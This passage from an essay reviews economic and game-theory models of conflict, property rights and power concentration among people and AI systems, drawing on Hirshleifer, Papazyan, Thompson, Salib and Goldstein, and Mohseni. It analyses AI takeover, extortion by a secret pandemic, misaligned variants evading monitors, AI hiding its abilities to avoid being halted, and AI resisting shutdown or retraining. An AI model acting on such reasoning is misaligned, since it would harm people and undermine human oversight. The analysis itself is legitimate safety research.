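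Each farmer decides for himself, but many real contestants are groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to others. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) adds this problem to the model and gets the opposite result on stability. Groups can keep both fighting and producing when decisiveness is above 1, even if each member needs a high income. However, as decisiveness rises, the balance becomes easier to upset and fewer groups can survive.

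This may not be very reassuring about AI systems. Copies of one model that shared all their aims would have no reason to shirk, since each would care about the group's success as much as its own. They would resemble Hirshleifer's farmers more than Hausken's groups.

### Disorder and hierarchy

When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources for long, or a more organised system such as a hierarchy. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves so much that no patch of water is worth defending, and each fish eats what it finds. AI systems might operate this way if they ran on whatever computers they could break into and moved on before the owners noticed. They would still compete for computing power but have no particular computers to defend.

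Hierarchy can take several forms. *Securing the Environment and Securing States* (2013) describes a model by the economists Konrad and Skaperdas in which bandits raid peasants. The peasants may each guard their own farm, which is anarchy, or organise a common force, which protects them all without a ruler. Alternatively, a single ruler may protect them in return for a share of what they produce, or several lords may each do so and end up fighting one another.

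Wittenberg finds that predation is lowest both when seizing things is very ineffective and when one party has become marginal. A decline in fighting therefore does not always mean that the weak are better off, and an observer who counted only raids might not be able to tell the two situations apart.

### Power in a few hands

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models how hierarchy might emerge from competition. Several families compete in every period for a prize worth 1. Each can build up power, such as weapons, money for lobbying or political connections. Power decays unless its owner keeps paying for it, and building it quickly costs disproportionately more. A family with power x wins with a probability proportional to e^(λx), where λ measures how strongly power affects the result. Even a family with no power has a small chance of winning.

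An extra unit of power is worth roughly λ × p × (1 − p) to a family whose chance of winning is p. This value is largest when p is one half, so closely matched rivals keep driving each other to build more, while a family that has fallen far behind gives up and lets its power decay. Depending on the starting point, all the families may end up equally powerful, a few may stay in the race while the rest drop out, or one may rule alone.

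In a large group, even equally powerful rivals have little reason to keep matching each other's power. If N families are equally powerful, each wins with probability 1/N. Suppose λ is 4 and keeping one more unit of power means giving up 0.5.

| Equal families | Value of an extra unit of power |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.19 |

Six families can remain equally armed, but with seven, the extra power is no longer worth its upkeep. If power has no cap, an oligarchy of up to six families passes the same test, however many powerless families there are. With these numbers, Papazyan's formula for the largest stable oligarchy gives fifteen, which conflicts with the paper's own stability condition because an extra unit of power would then be worth only 0.25, half its upkeep.

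A dictatorship can survive in a group of any size. With the same numbers, the dictator stops building power once its chance of winning reaches about 85 per cent, and the other members share the remaining 15 per cent, whether there are nine of them or ninety-nine. The dictator needs more power to reach 85 per cent in the larger group, because the other members' small chances add up.

Papazyan concludes that power in large enough societies must become concentrated in a few hands unless outsiders intervene. But the model also allows everyone to be equal by having no power. By Papazyan's condition, this equality is stable if acquiring a first unit of power uses up more than it brings in. With a hundred powerless families, that unit would bring in only about 0.04. The conclusion therefore holds more clearly for societies that start out armed than for those that start out disarmed.

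A sudden jump in power could still upset the disarmed society. If one of the hundred families acquired 0.5 units of power overnight, its chance of winning would rise to about 7 per cent. Another unit would be worth 0.26, less than its upkeep, so the advantage would fade. If the family acquired a whole unit, its chance would be about 36 per cent. Another unit would then be worth 0.92, more than its upkeep, so the family would keep building until it ruled everybody. An AI system whose abilities improved abruptly might be in this position, whereas rivals that improved gradually would have time to fall back.

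Decisiveness has a less simple effect here than in Hirshleifer's model. Raising decisiveness (λ) from 4 to 8 would let fourteen equally armed families stay equal instead of six, because a family that fell slightly behind would lose so much. In a society that was already unequal, the same increase could instead speed up the concentration of power. Papazyan notes that extremely patient players would all keep the maximum amount of power, since they would weigh a temporary loss against a permanent gain. They would be equal but would keep spending resources on weapons forever.

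The families in this model produce nothing and cannot form alliances. Papazyan is extending the model to include productive investment, and suggests adding coalitions, which might counteract the concentration of power. The main version also fixes the size of the prize, but more equal arrangements can survive if the prize grows fast enough as the group gets larger. Rapid economic growth from AI might have this effect, but only if the number of contestants does not grow much faster than the wealth they are fighting over.

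### A ruler that takes only part

If one AI system dominates, people might not lose everything. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. He first assumes that governments can punish the AI for theft, then that it is too strong to punish. He argues that in three further cases the AI's own interests may still restrain it.

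In one of these cases, people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that would take less, so if the local AI takes everything today, it loses much of what it could take later. In another, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave, but people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a country's output will want to preserve that output.

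The condition is the same in both cases. Suppose taking everything yields 100 now and 20 in each later period, while taking a moderate part yields 40 in every period. If the AI values a unit in the next period at δ times a unit today, taking a moderate part is worth 40/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Taking a moderate part is at least as good when δ is 0.75 or more, and an AI with a lower δ takes everything at once.

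In the remaining case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People could respond by producing only enough to live on, leaving little to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay them for zinc before they produced it. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI will then pay if it values zinc delivered later at least 0.6 times as much as zinc delivered now.

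| Situation | What people get if the AI is patient enough | What they get if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| They can leave for a rival | They lose a part every period | They lose everything once, then a smaller amount to the rival each period |
| One AI has a long-run stake | They lose a part every period | They lose what they have, and the AI keeps taking whatever they still produce |
| They can withhold future output | They sell their zinc and do as well as possible | The AI ignores them and they live at subsistence level |

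In Thompson's model, people who sell on credit get their best possible result, as good as if they traded under an effective government. This contradicts his claim that people become worse off with each case. Sellers do better than under the patient ruler mainly because they can now refuse to produce a surplus. The model doesn't allow the AI to force them to work. If it could, it would have less need to pay in advance. Thompson does discuss enslavement in his conclusion, where he argues that a patient AI would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that increased what it could extract from them.

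The argument also depends on people producing more for the AI than it could get by replacing them. Thompson's reason for expecting this is comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might leave the job to them and use its computing power for harder problems. But people need land, food and energy, which the AI might instead use to run simple machines. If replacing people brought in 50 every period instead of 20, the AI would gain more by taking everything than by accepting a steady 40, however patient it was. Greater patience would then make people less safe, because the AI would care more about the extra 10 it could collect in every future period.

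Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a backup doesn't protect the AI's territory, and a ruler that expects to lose its territory has less reason to be patient. Suppose an AI's discount factor δ would be 0.95 under secure rule, but each period it has a 25 per cent chance of losing its territory to a rival. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, which is below the 0.75 it needs for restraint. The rivals that give people somewhere to go can therefore also make their ruler more predatory. Thompson avoids this problem by giving each AI a secure monopoly on theft in its own area. Hirshleifer's model addresses whether rival AI systems would respect such borders, which depends largely on decisiveness.

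### What AI might do to decisiveness

None of these works measures how decisive fighting between AI systems would be. The rest of this section consists of inferences from the models.

Fast copying would probably make existing leads grow faster. A state that conquers a city has to govern people who may hate it, and may wait years before the city adds to its army. An AI that captured a data centre could replace the AIs running there with its own copies, perhaps within hours. Captured resources would then turn into fighting strength almost at once, which is what makes high decisiveness so dangerous in Hirshleifer's model. If fighting were not very decisive, copying would speed up the return to equality, because the weaker side could use its remaining computers just as quickly.

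Attacks on software can produce very lopsided results. If two AI systems each ran a thousand identical servers, the first to find a flaw in them might capture all of the other's servers in a day, so a slight lead in research would decide the conflict. If every server were set up differently, each would require a separate attack, and extra effort would bring diminishing returns. Varied software and quick repairs should therefore lower decisiveness. Making attacks harder would not necessarily do so, since the first system able to mount one might still win everything.

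Assets that nobody can capture have a clearer effect. Suppose the two farmers, who have 100 acres between them, can each put 25 acres permanently out of the other's reach. Only 50 acres are at stake, although both still use all their land to support their fighting. If q is the fraction of land exposed, a small lead is multiplied by about m × q each season, so anarchy can withstand a decisiveness m of up to about 1/q. Protecting half the land raises the limit from 1 to 2, and protecting a third raises it to 1.5. When m is 1.5 and half the land is safe, a farmer with 60 acres has about 57 after one season. He would have about 65 if all the land were exposed.

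An AI can hide copies of itself in many places, but it needs computers and electricity to run them, and chips and power stations are much harder to hide. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength, which can prevent a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Backups that everyone knows about but nobody can destroy would reduce this problem.

A dormant backup needs almost no income, so AI systems could probably endure an anarchy that people could not. Suppose one of the four farmers in the earlier example stands for people, who need 15 units of food, and the other three are AI systems that each need the equivalent of 1. At a decisiveness of 0.5, each farmer gets about 14 units. The AI systems can survive on that indefinitely, but the people starve, and each AI's income rises to 20 once the people are gone.

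## Whether law can keep peace among agents with different values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that a law all parties accept matters most. People could then live on retirement income from what they own. On this view, an AI need not care about pensioners as long as it pays them what it owes. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues against this and several other hopes that people can do well alongside AI whatever the AI cares about.

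Barnett made a case similar to Hanson's in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and in discussion with a critic. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it steals, its victims may have it shut down, and it will then get no more paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can buy paperclips and doesn't need to steal. Barnett thinks a carefully chosen set of rights and rules would leave the great majority of misaligned AI systems with no strong reason to harm people. He grants that this wouldn't work on an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he expects such aims to be rare.

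The critic replied that human society works partly because almost everyone badly wants to fit in, and AI systems may not want to. An AI that wants paperclips gets more of them if it can own property, but it may get still more if it can also secretly start a pandemic, since machines don't fall ill. Barnett thinks people seldom scheme against each other mainly because they seldom gain from it. When people do gain from scheming, it spreads, as cheating did when students found they could use ChatGPT. He regards respect for property and contracts as a learned habit that survived because it worked, and expects AI systems in similar situations to learn it too.

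If Barnett is right, peace depends on crime not paying, so somebody has to be willing to punish it.

### Why anyone enforces a rule

Police and judges are agents too, so they need a reason to enforce the law. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, cites work that treats law as a way for agents to coordinate, including *What Is Law?* (2012) by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast. In this account, agents punish a breach because they expect others to punish it too.

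Suppose Ana and Bea buy flour from the same miller, who gives them less than they pay for. Either can boycott him by using a mill further away, which costs her 2. He goes on cheating if only one of them boycotts him, but if both do, he has to become honest, which is worth 5 to each.

| | Bea boycotts | Bea keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| Ana boycotts | 3, 3 | -2, 0 |
| Ana keeps buying | 0, -2 | 0, 0 |

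There are two equilibria, one in which both women boycott the miller and one in which both put up with him. Ana gains on average by boycotting only if she thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that Bea will join her. She may doubt that Bea will, because she doesn't know what Bea counts as cheating. A public rule about weights helps, because each woman then knows that the other will recognise the same breach. The rule can help even if their values differ, for example if Ana wants the flour for bread and Bea wants it for her pigs.

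AI systems with different aims could restrain each other in the same way. But this reasoning doesn't determine whom the rule protects. If every AI expected the others to punish theft from an AI but ignore theft from a person, none would gain by departing from that practice. People therefore need AI systems to obey a law that covers people too.

### Protection from deletion

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is its maker's property and so can't own anything or enforce a bargain. If a company could replace its AI with one whose goals better fit the company's, it would want to shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI would have reason to resist. Since the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, the AI might treat people in general as its enemy. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, because it would already expect to be shut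 down or retrained.

They call this the state of nature and describe it with the following payoffs, the AI's first.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in the apple raid, the only equilibrium is mutual attack. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. The model treats humans as one player and AI systems as another, which Barnett would dispute.

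An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, while still letting people make it work for them. In the model, this moves 1,500 of the payoff from people to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, so it obeys. People get 3,500 if they exploit it and 3,000 if they leave it alone, so they exploit it.

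For this to work, the transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI would rather rebel. People must also keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone. When a lone attacker gets 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. When a lone attacker gets 3,999, a transfer of 1,001 leaves people with only 2,998, and no other amount works either. A workable transfer exists only when a lone attacker gets more than 4,000. Below that, the state of nature can still be a prisoner's dilemma, but protection from deletion cannot resolve it.

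Even where the peace holds, it oddly depends on people exploiting the AI. If they left it alone instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The protection is also hard to trust, because everything the AI gains from it comes from people, who would profit by taking it back. They may want to do so soon if the AI is growing stronger.

### Contract, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems some of the rights that companies have. The most important is the right to make contracts. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. Without a court, they face another prisoner's dilemma. A court makes whoever cheats compensate the victim, and both parties bear some of the cost of the dispute.

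| What a trader gets | Both perform | Only the other performs | Neither performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a court | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| With a court | 3 | 2 | 1 |

People and AI systems can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if the AI systems broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. They can, however, make enforceable contracts for ordinary things, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

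Contracts are of little use to an AI unless it can also own property and sue for damage. If it couldn't own property, its owner could take the computing time back. If it couldn't sue, people could threaten to wreck it unless it accepted worse terms. The article gives the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took its victims' assets. Foreign merchants could no longer recover loans from those it imprisoned, and became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants.

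A single trade brings each side 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000. But the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001. The model then has a peaceful equilibrium in which both sides prefer trading to attacking.

This result depends on more patience than the article suggests. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of rounds required. But if each round is worth 0.99 times the one before it, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. Trade is worth more than an attack in this example only if that factor is above 0.9994. The sums are illustrative, so the ratio between them matters more than their size. If a year's trade were worth 5 per cent of what an attack could seize, an AI would have to value next year's gains at more than 95 per cent of this year's to prefer trade.

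The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back all its earnings from trade. An AI that could keep those earnings would compare an attack only with future trade, and would do better to attack once fewer than 1,667 rounds remained. If both sides knew which round would be the last, each would want to attack before the other, which would move the attack earlier, round by round, back to the start. The article accepts that peace depends on trade having no known end.

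The peace can therefore last only as long as people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, rely on comparative advantage. An AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it might gain more by seizing the power supply and letting them starve. The outcome could depend more on which resource is scarce than on how intelligent the AI is.

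### Whether the law makes the difference

Perhaps trade is valuable enough that people and AI systems would respect each other's property without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein consider two traditions that might support this idea in a section headed "Is Law Irrelevant?" Realists in international relations hold that states follow international law only when it suits them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms.

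They reply that AI companies, judges and police officers already operate within a working legal system. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law just because doing so would be wise, and a company is unlikely to give an outdated AI system its own bank account. Informal norms also work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and an economy full of AI systems would involve many strangers.

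Changing the law could matter even if it didn't affect anyone's payoffs. Once long-run trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as Ana's did with the miller. If trade is worth V to each side and the other side will trade with probability p, trading brings pV on average. Attacking brings 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better when p is above 1,000/(V − 4,000).

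| Value of long-run trade to each side | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

At the article's threshold of 1,667 rounds, each side has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein say that risk dominance, a standard test for choosing between equilibria, also favours cooperation. In a game like this one, the test asks which choice is better if the other side is equally likely to make either. But trade passes this test only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds.

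Legal rights could help by raising each side's confidence in the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them early, while people could still dominate AI systems and take everything they produce. Giving up that profit would be a more convincing sign of good intentions than a promise. A later government could repeal the law, so an AI's confidence would probably depend on how long the rights had lasted and how many people profited from them.

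### AI that is too weak or too strong

Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AI systems rights applies only to AI of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. A sufficiently powerful system could defeat people at little risk and might need nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein write of that case, "We are dead either way." They expect the range of moderate power to be wide, because even a very capable AI might lose something in a war or gain something from trade.

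Rights could help an AI leave that range. It might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become more capable or buy weapons, and attack once it no longer had anything to fear or gain from people. People would then lose a war they might have won earlier.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. Once AI systems can own property, fines might deter them, because they would have something to lose. People could also deter a takeover by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if one happened, since losing the chips would hurt the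 AI more than it hurt people.

These duties are needed because an AI might escape human control, and the same risk makes them hard to enforce. A fine deters an AI only if it expects the court to collect the money, and an AI close to escaping may expect to avoid paying.

### A peace that is worse than the past

Salib and Goldstein mainly compare peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares peace with life before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection may be better off than if he refused, but he is worse off than before the gang arrived.

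In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people have a share x and can use resources s times as productively as before AI, their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI makes the resources ten times as productive, people could give up nine-tenths of them without becoming worse off, because a share of 0.1 would still give them a welfare of 0.63.

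Whether an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them that tenth depends on what fraction of its full productivity it would lose without their help, and what fraction of its potential output they could make it lose if bargaining failed. The most it would give up is the sum of these two fractions, provided people need little to keep working.

| AI's independence | AI's cost of conflict | Most it would leave people | Enough to match life before AI? |
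|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |

People would also lose from conflict. Suppose that in the second row, failed bargaining would leave them with half the welfare they had before AI. They would then accept any share above 0.038, and the AI would leave them any share below 0.05. Both sides would therefore prefer a deal in that range to war. But under such a deal, people's welfare would be at most 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI, and an AI that bargained hard could push it down to almost 0.32.

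A "yes" in the table means only that a good enough deal is possible. An AI with enough bargaining power might offer people just enough to keep them working, even if it depended on them heavily. Competition between AI systems for human partners would improve the offer, but only up to the value of what people contributed. If several groups of people could supply the same thing, they might undercut each other until each got no more than it would without a deal.

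Capability by itself doesn't change the table, because it increases what the AI can produce alone as much as what it can produce with people. But Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent and harder to hurt. If people could destroy 20 units of output, an AI that could produce 100 would lose 20 per cent, so it would rather leave people a 10 per cent share. An AI that could produce 1,000 would lose only 2 per cent, so it would rather take the loss than leave people that share.

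### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, anything it leaves them is a gift. Mohseni measures alignment by the weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on its own goal. At a capability of 10, a share of 0.1 would have produced 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit of the AI's goal. It gives people 0.63 units of welfare. The AI gains from the gift only if

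alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 1,

so its alignment must be at least 0.61. At a capability of 100, the same gift costs 10 units, and the requirement rises to 0.94. These are minimum figures. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would need 0.73 and 0.96, because a slightly less caring AI would give people something but less than a tenth.

The numbers depend on the units used for the AI's goal and for human welfare, so nobody could test a real system and find that it scored 0.94. They are less informative than the general pattern, which is that the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI always has a use for more resources and that use becomes more valuable as its capability grows.

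This objection shows that an AI's willingness to keep trading isn't enough to make the terms good for people. It is strongest where trade protects people least. It doesn't contradict Salib and Goldstein's claim about moderately powerful AI, which may still need people or fear them.

### When misaligned variants spread

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so a population of them can change even if no single system does. Mohseni considers what happens if the variants that keep more resources multiply faster. An aligned variant that leaves people 10 per cent of its resources keeps 90 per cent. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but loses some resources if monitors catch it. If monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned systems and take half of what they have, the average loss is 15 per cent, which is more than the aligned variant gives up, and the misaligned systems die out.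 If monitors catch only 15 per cent, the average loss is 7.5 per cent and the misaligned systems spread.

The population can also have a tipping point if its own members do the monitoring. Mohseni assumes that detection falls proportionally as the share of misaligned systems rises. Misaligned systems then take over if their share is above the tipping point and die out if it is below. The following examples again assume that a system loses half its resources when monitors catch it.

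| Detection rate when nearly all systems are aligned | Share aligned systems leave people | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 75% misaligned |
| 25% | 0.1 | 20% misaligned |
| 80% | 0.3 | 25% misaligned |

More generous systems are easier to displace because they give up more. Better detection helps, but a monitor that depends on the same kind of AI may fail when people need it most.

Developers may copy the system their customers like rather than the one that keeps the most for itself. Mohseni compares this to breeding domestic animals and counts it as a sanction too, since a system that loses customers loses resources. The worry is therefore greatest for systems that hide what they keep, or that can buy their own computers and no longer need a developer to copy them.

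### Who would enforce the law

Using monitors raises the problem of enforcement again. Mohseni argues that if a law still protects people after they have lost their leverage, something other than people must be enforcing it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the enforcer is a constraint built into each AI, that constraint is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, people depend on whoever controls it.

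Hadfield and Weingast's account suggests a partial answer. Ana boycotted the miller for her own sake, not Bea's. AI systems might likewise punish another AI system for robbing people because they all relied on the same property law and wanted to know that it still worked. Their power to punish could also grow with the offender's power to resist, whereas a fixed human threat would matter less as the offender grew more powerful. Mohseni's results on bargaining don't rule this out, because they mostly treat AI as a single party.

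But AI systems could easily agree to protect only each other. A theft from a person would then alarm them only if it made a theft from an AI more likely. Barnett suggests that they might want a norm against harming weaker agents, since the strongest systems today may later be weaker than newer ones. This gives older systems a reason to support the norm, but the newest and strongest may expect to stay strong by upgrading themselves.

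People's property would probably be safer if it were hard to separate from that of AI systems. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, an AI that seized human property would also harm other AI systems. Those systems could then have a reason to defend people even if they didn't care about them. This protection would weaken if the AI systems could compensate each other and leave people out.

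### Satiable goals and other replies

The case for requiring nearly perfect alignment assumes that AI goals are insatiable. An AI that wanted to run one observatory forever, for example, might need little more once it had enough chips and power. In Mohseni's simulations, when the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could do people great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't. Those figures depend on the ranges chosen for the simulation, but the difference shows that this assumption greatly affects how much alignment is required.

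Growth could have a similar effect. If human productivity rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, people would need a share of only 0.01 to be as well off as before. The minimum alignment at a capability of 100 would then fall from 0.94 back to 0.61. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, and that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to support them, however little they needed.

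An AI that doesn't need people might also not need anything they have. Barnett compares people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers, who are too few and too weak to obstruct most other people's plans. It would be easy to harm them, but there would be little reason to. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking any of it. But if the AI wants their land, it might take it without hating them, just as people rarely hate the wild animals whose forests they clear.

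Barnett thinks people would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance themselves to keep up with AI. The ability to negotiate makes it easier for AIs to reach agreements with people, but people also need something to offer. American horses were once valuable too, and most of them disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

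A more practical reply is to build institutions while people still have leverage. Mohseni supports this and models people who can halt the move to more independent AI after an early period of cooperation. They may halt it even when both sides could gain from continuing, because the stronger AI can't credibly promise them a good share. In one worked example, these wasteful halts happened in 65 per cent of the later situations considered when the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8, because the moderately aligned AI treated people so well at first that they had more to lose. The halts disappeared when its alignment was at least 0.998.

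If an AI could make a binding commitment to a future share, the wasteful halts would disappear even if the AI were less closely aligned. But people would have to obtain the commitment before the AI became strong enough to dictate its terms or outwit the enforcer, and they would have to know when that was about to happen. If they planned to halt any highly capable AI, even an aligned one might hide its abilities to avoid being stopped. Mohseni therefore warns against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

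It is hard to decide when to give AI systems legal rights. Early rights may persuade AI systems that people mean to cooperate, but property also gives AI systems resources they could use to become independent. Salib and Goldstein propose duties to prevent this independence, and people would have to establish those duties before any trouble starts, when they grant the rights.

### What a settlement would be worth

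Barnett's critic argued that a negotiated settlement between people and AI could be extortion. Suppose an AI expects to double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, even after allowing for a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. In theory, people could pay it not to, which would leave both sides better off than a pandemic would. But an AI that could profit from a secret attack might not be able to threaten one openly. If it could, and people paid, it or another AI could soon return and demand far more.

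The critic expected the terms to get worse for people as AI grew stronger and people had less to offer. Eventually, the AI systems might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Technically, this could still be better for both sides than a war that people were certain to lose.

Barnett answered that in the near term, a pandemic would hurt the economy that AI systems depended on and provoke the survivors, who would still control much of the physical world. He added that later, AI systems would have less to fear from people and so less reason to attack them. His first answer is convincing while people are strong. The second explains why an AI might not bother to kill people, but not why an AI that wanted their resources would offer a good price.

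An enforced law of property would improve the settlement by changing what happens when talks fail. Under anarchy, the parties may fight, so the stronger one can demand more. If the law held, each would keep what it has, and an owner could turn down a bad offer without having to win a war. Thompson's patient ruler leaves people part of their output so that it can take more later, but it gives them no such right to refuse.

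Even then, some people would do better than others. Mohseni points out that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and materials without any violence. Someone who owned land could sell or rent it at a high price, but someone who rented a home and lived on wages would face higher costs just as those wages disappeared. Hanson's retirement income is only available to people who own something or have a claim on those who do.

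Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of people control what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92. For the other 95 per cent to be better off too, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. The groups differ because the example assumes that most people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority had the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at 0.5 either.

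## What experiments with people and the historical record show

The agents in the models described so far calculate perfectly and have only the goals the modeller gives them. Experiments with paid volunteers show how often real people fight in similar situations.

### Stealing with no police

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, put 72 students into twelve groups of six. Each student started with 19 to 29 units, with more for those who did better in a short quiz. A unit earned a little under a tenth of a cent per second. Students could turn some of their units into weapons or defences, which earned nothing. If an attacker had *a* weapons and the target had *d* defences, the attack succeeded with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), and a successful attack took one unit. The attacker then had to wait 20 seconds before trying again. The formula is the same as the one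 for Hirshleifer's farmers with a decisiveness of 1, though a farmer could win much more at a time.

Theft paid well. A single weapon always succeeded against someone with no defences. A unit stolen halfway through the 40-minute session would earn the thief about 92 cents by the end if nobody stole it back. The weapon would have earned only about 2 cents in the half-minute the thief took to prepare the attack and recover from it.

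If everyone had left everyone else alone, the average student would have earned about $44. The actual average was $14.50.

In half the groups, students could act only as individuals. In the other half, they could form alliances, whose members pooled their defences and could lend each other weapons. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people living under anarchy would form protective associations, and that one of these would eventually dominate and keep order.

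| | Individuals only | Alliances allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of possible wealth lost | 65% | 72% |
| Least lost by any group | 12% | 49% |
| Most lost by any group | 88% | 87% |
| Groups that reached full cooperation | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

With so few groups, the difference between 65 and 72 per cent could easily be chance. But the alliances didn't bring the order Nozick expected. In one session, all six students joined the same alliance and went on robbing each other as much as before.

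Order arose unaided in four of the twelve groups. In one, a student pointed out that nobody was earning any money, and another proposed that they stop stealing. A third added that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them." In another group, the students made peace early and spent much of the remaining time returning what they had stolen. Two rival alliances of three students each negotiated a truce after one side asked the other to put away its weapons as a sign of good faith.

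Smith and his coauthors credit these successes largely to leaders who kept urging the others to stop. Leadership can't be the whole explanation, because someone proposed peace in each of the six groups without alliances, and four of them kept fighting. In one of those four, nearly everyone wanted an agreement, but one student's refusal to commit prevented it.

The students could send each other messages throughout. Benjamin Powell (not the Powell who wrote on commitment problems) and Bart Wilson had earlier run eight sessions of a similar experiment without messages, in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* (2008). Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in average efficiency between those sessions and their own sessions without alliances, so being able to talk did not reliably improve efficiency.

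Being able to commit in advance may help more. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, let people in a contest under anarchy contribute to making everyone's property more secure. People contributed only when they could commit in advance, and then less than theory predicted, but there was less conflict and more production. Larger groups fought more and produced less, much as Hirshleifer's farmers did when more of them shared the same land.

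### Choosing a group that punishes

The people in these experiments had no easy way to punish a thief together. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a group whose members could punish each other and one whose members could not.

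After choosing a group, each person received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and the group shared it equally. Everyone also had another 20 units a round, so each member finished the round with 52 units if they all contributed their first 20, and 40 if nobody contributed. But each person did better by keeping their own units, whatever the others did. In the group with punishment, members then saw what everyone had contributed and could spend 1 unit either to take 3 from somebody or to give somebody 1.

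| | Group with punishment | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in round 1 | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution in round 1 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings in round 1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of people in round 30 | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution in round 30 | 19.4 | 0 |

At first, punishment was so heavy that people who chose the group that allowed it earned less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. From the fifth round on, however, generous contributors in that group earned more than people who contributed little or nothing in the group without punishment, and more and more people moved to the group with it. By the end, the threat of punishment was usually enough, and members seldom had to punish anyone.

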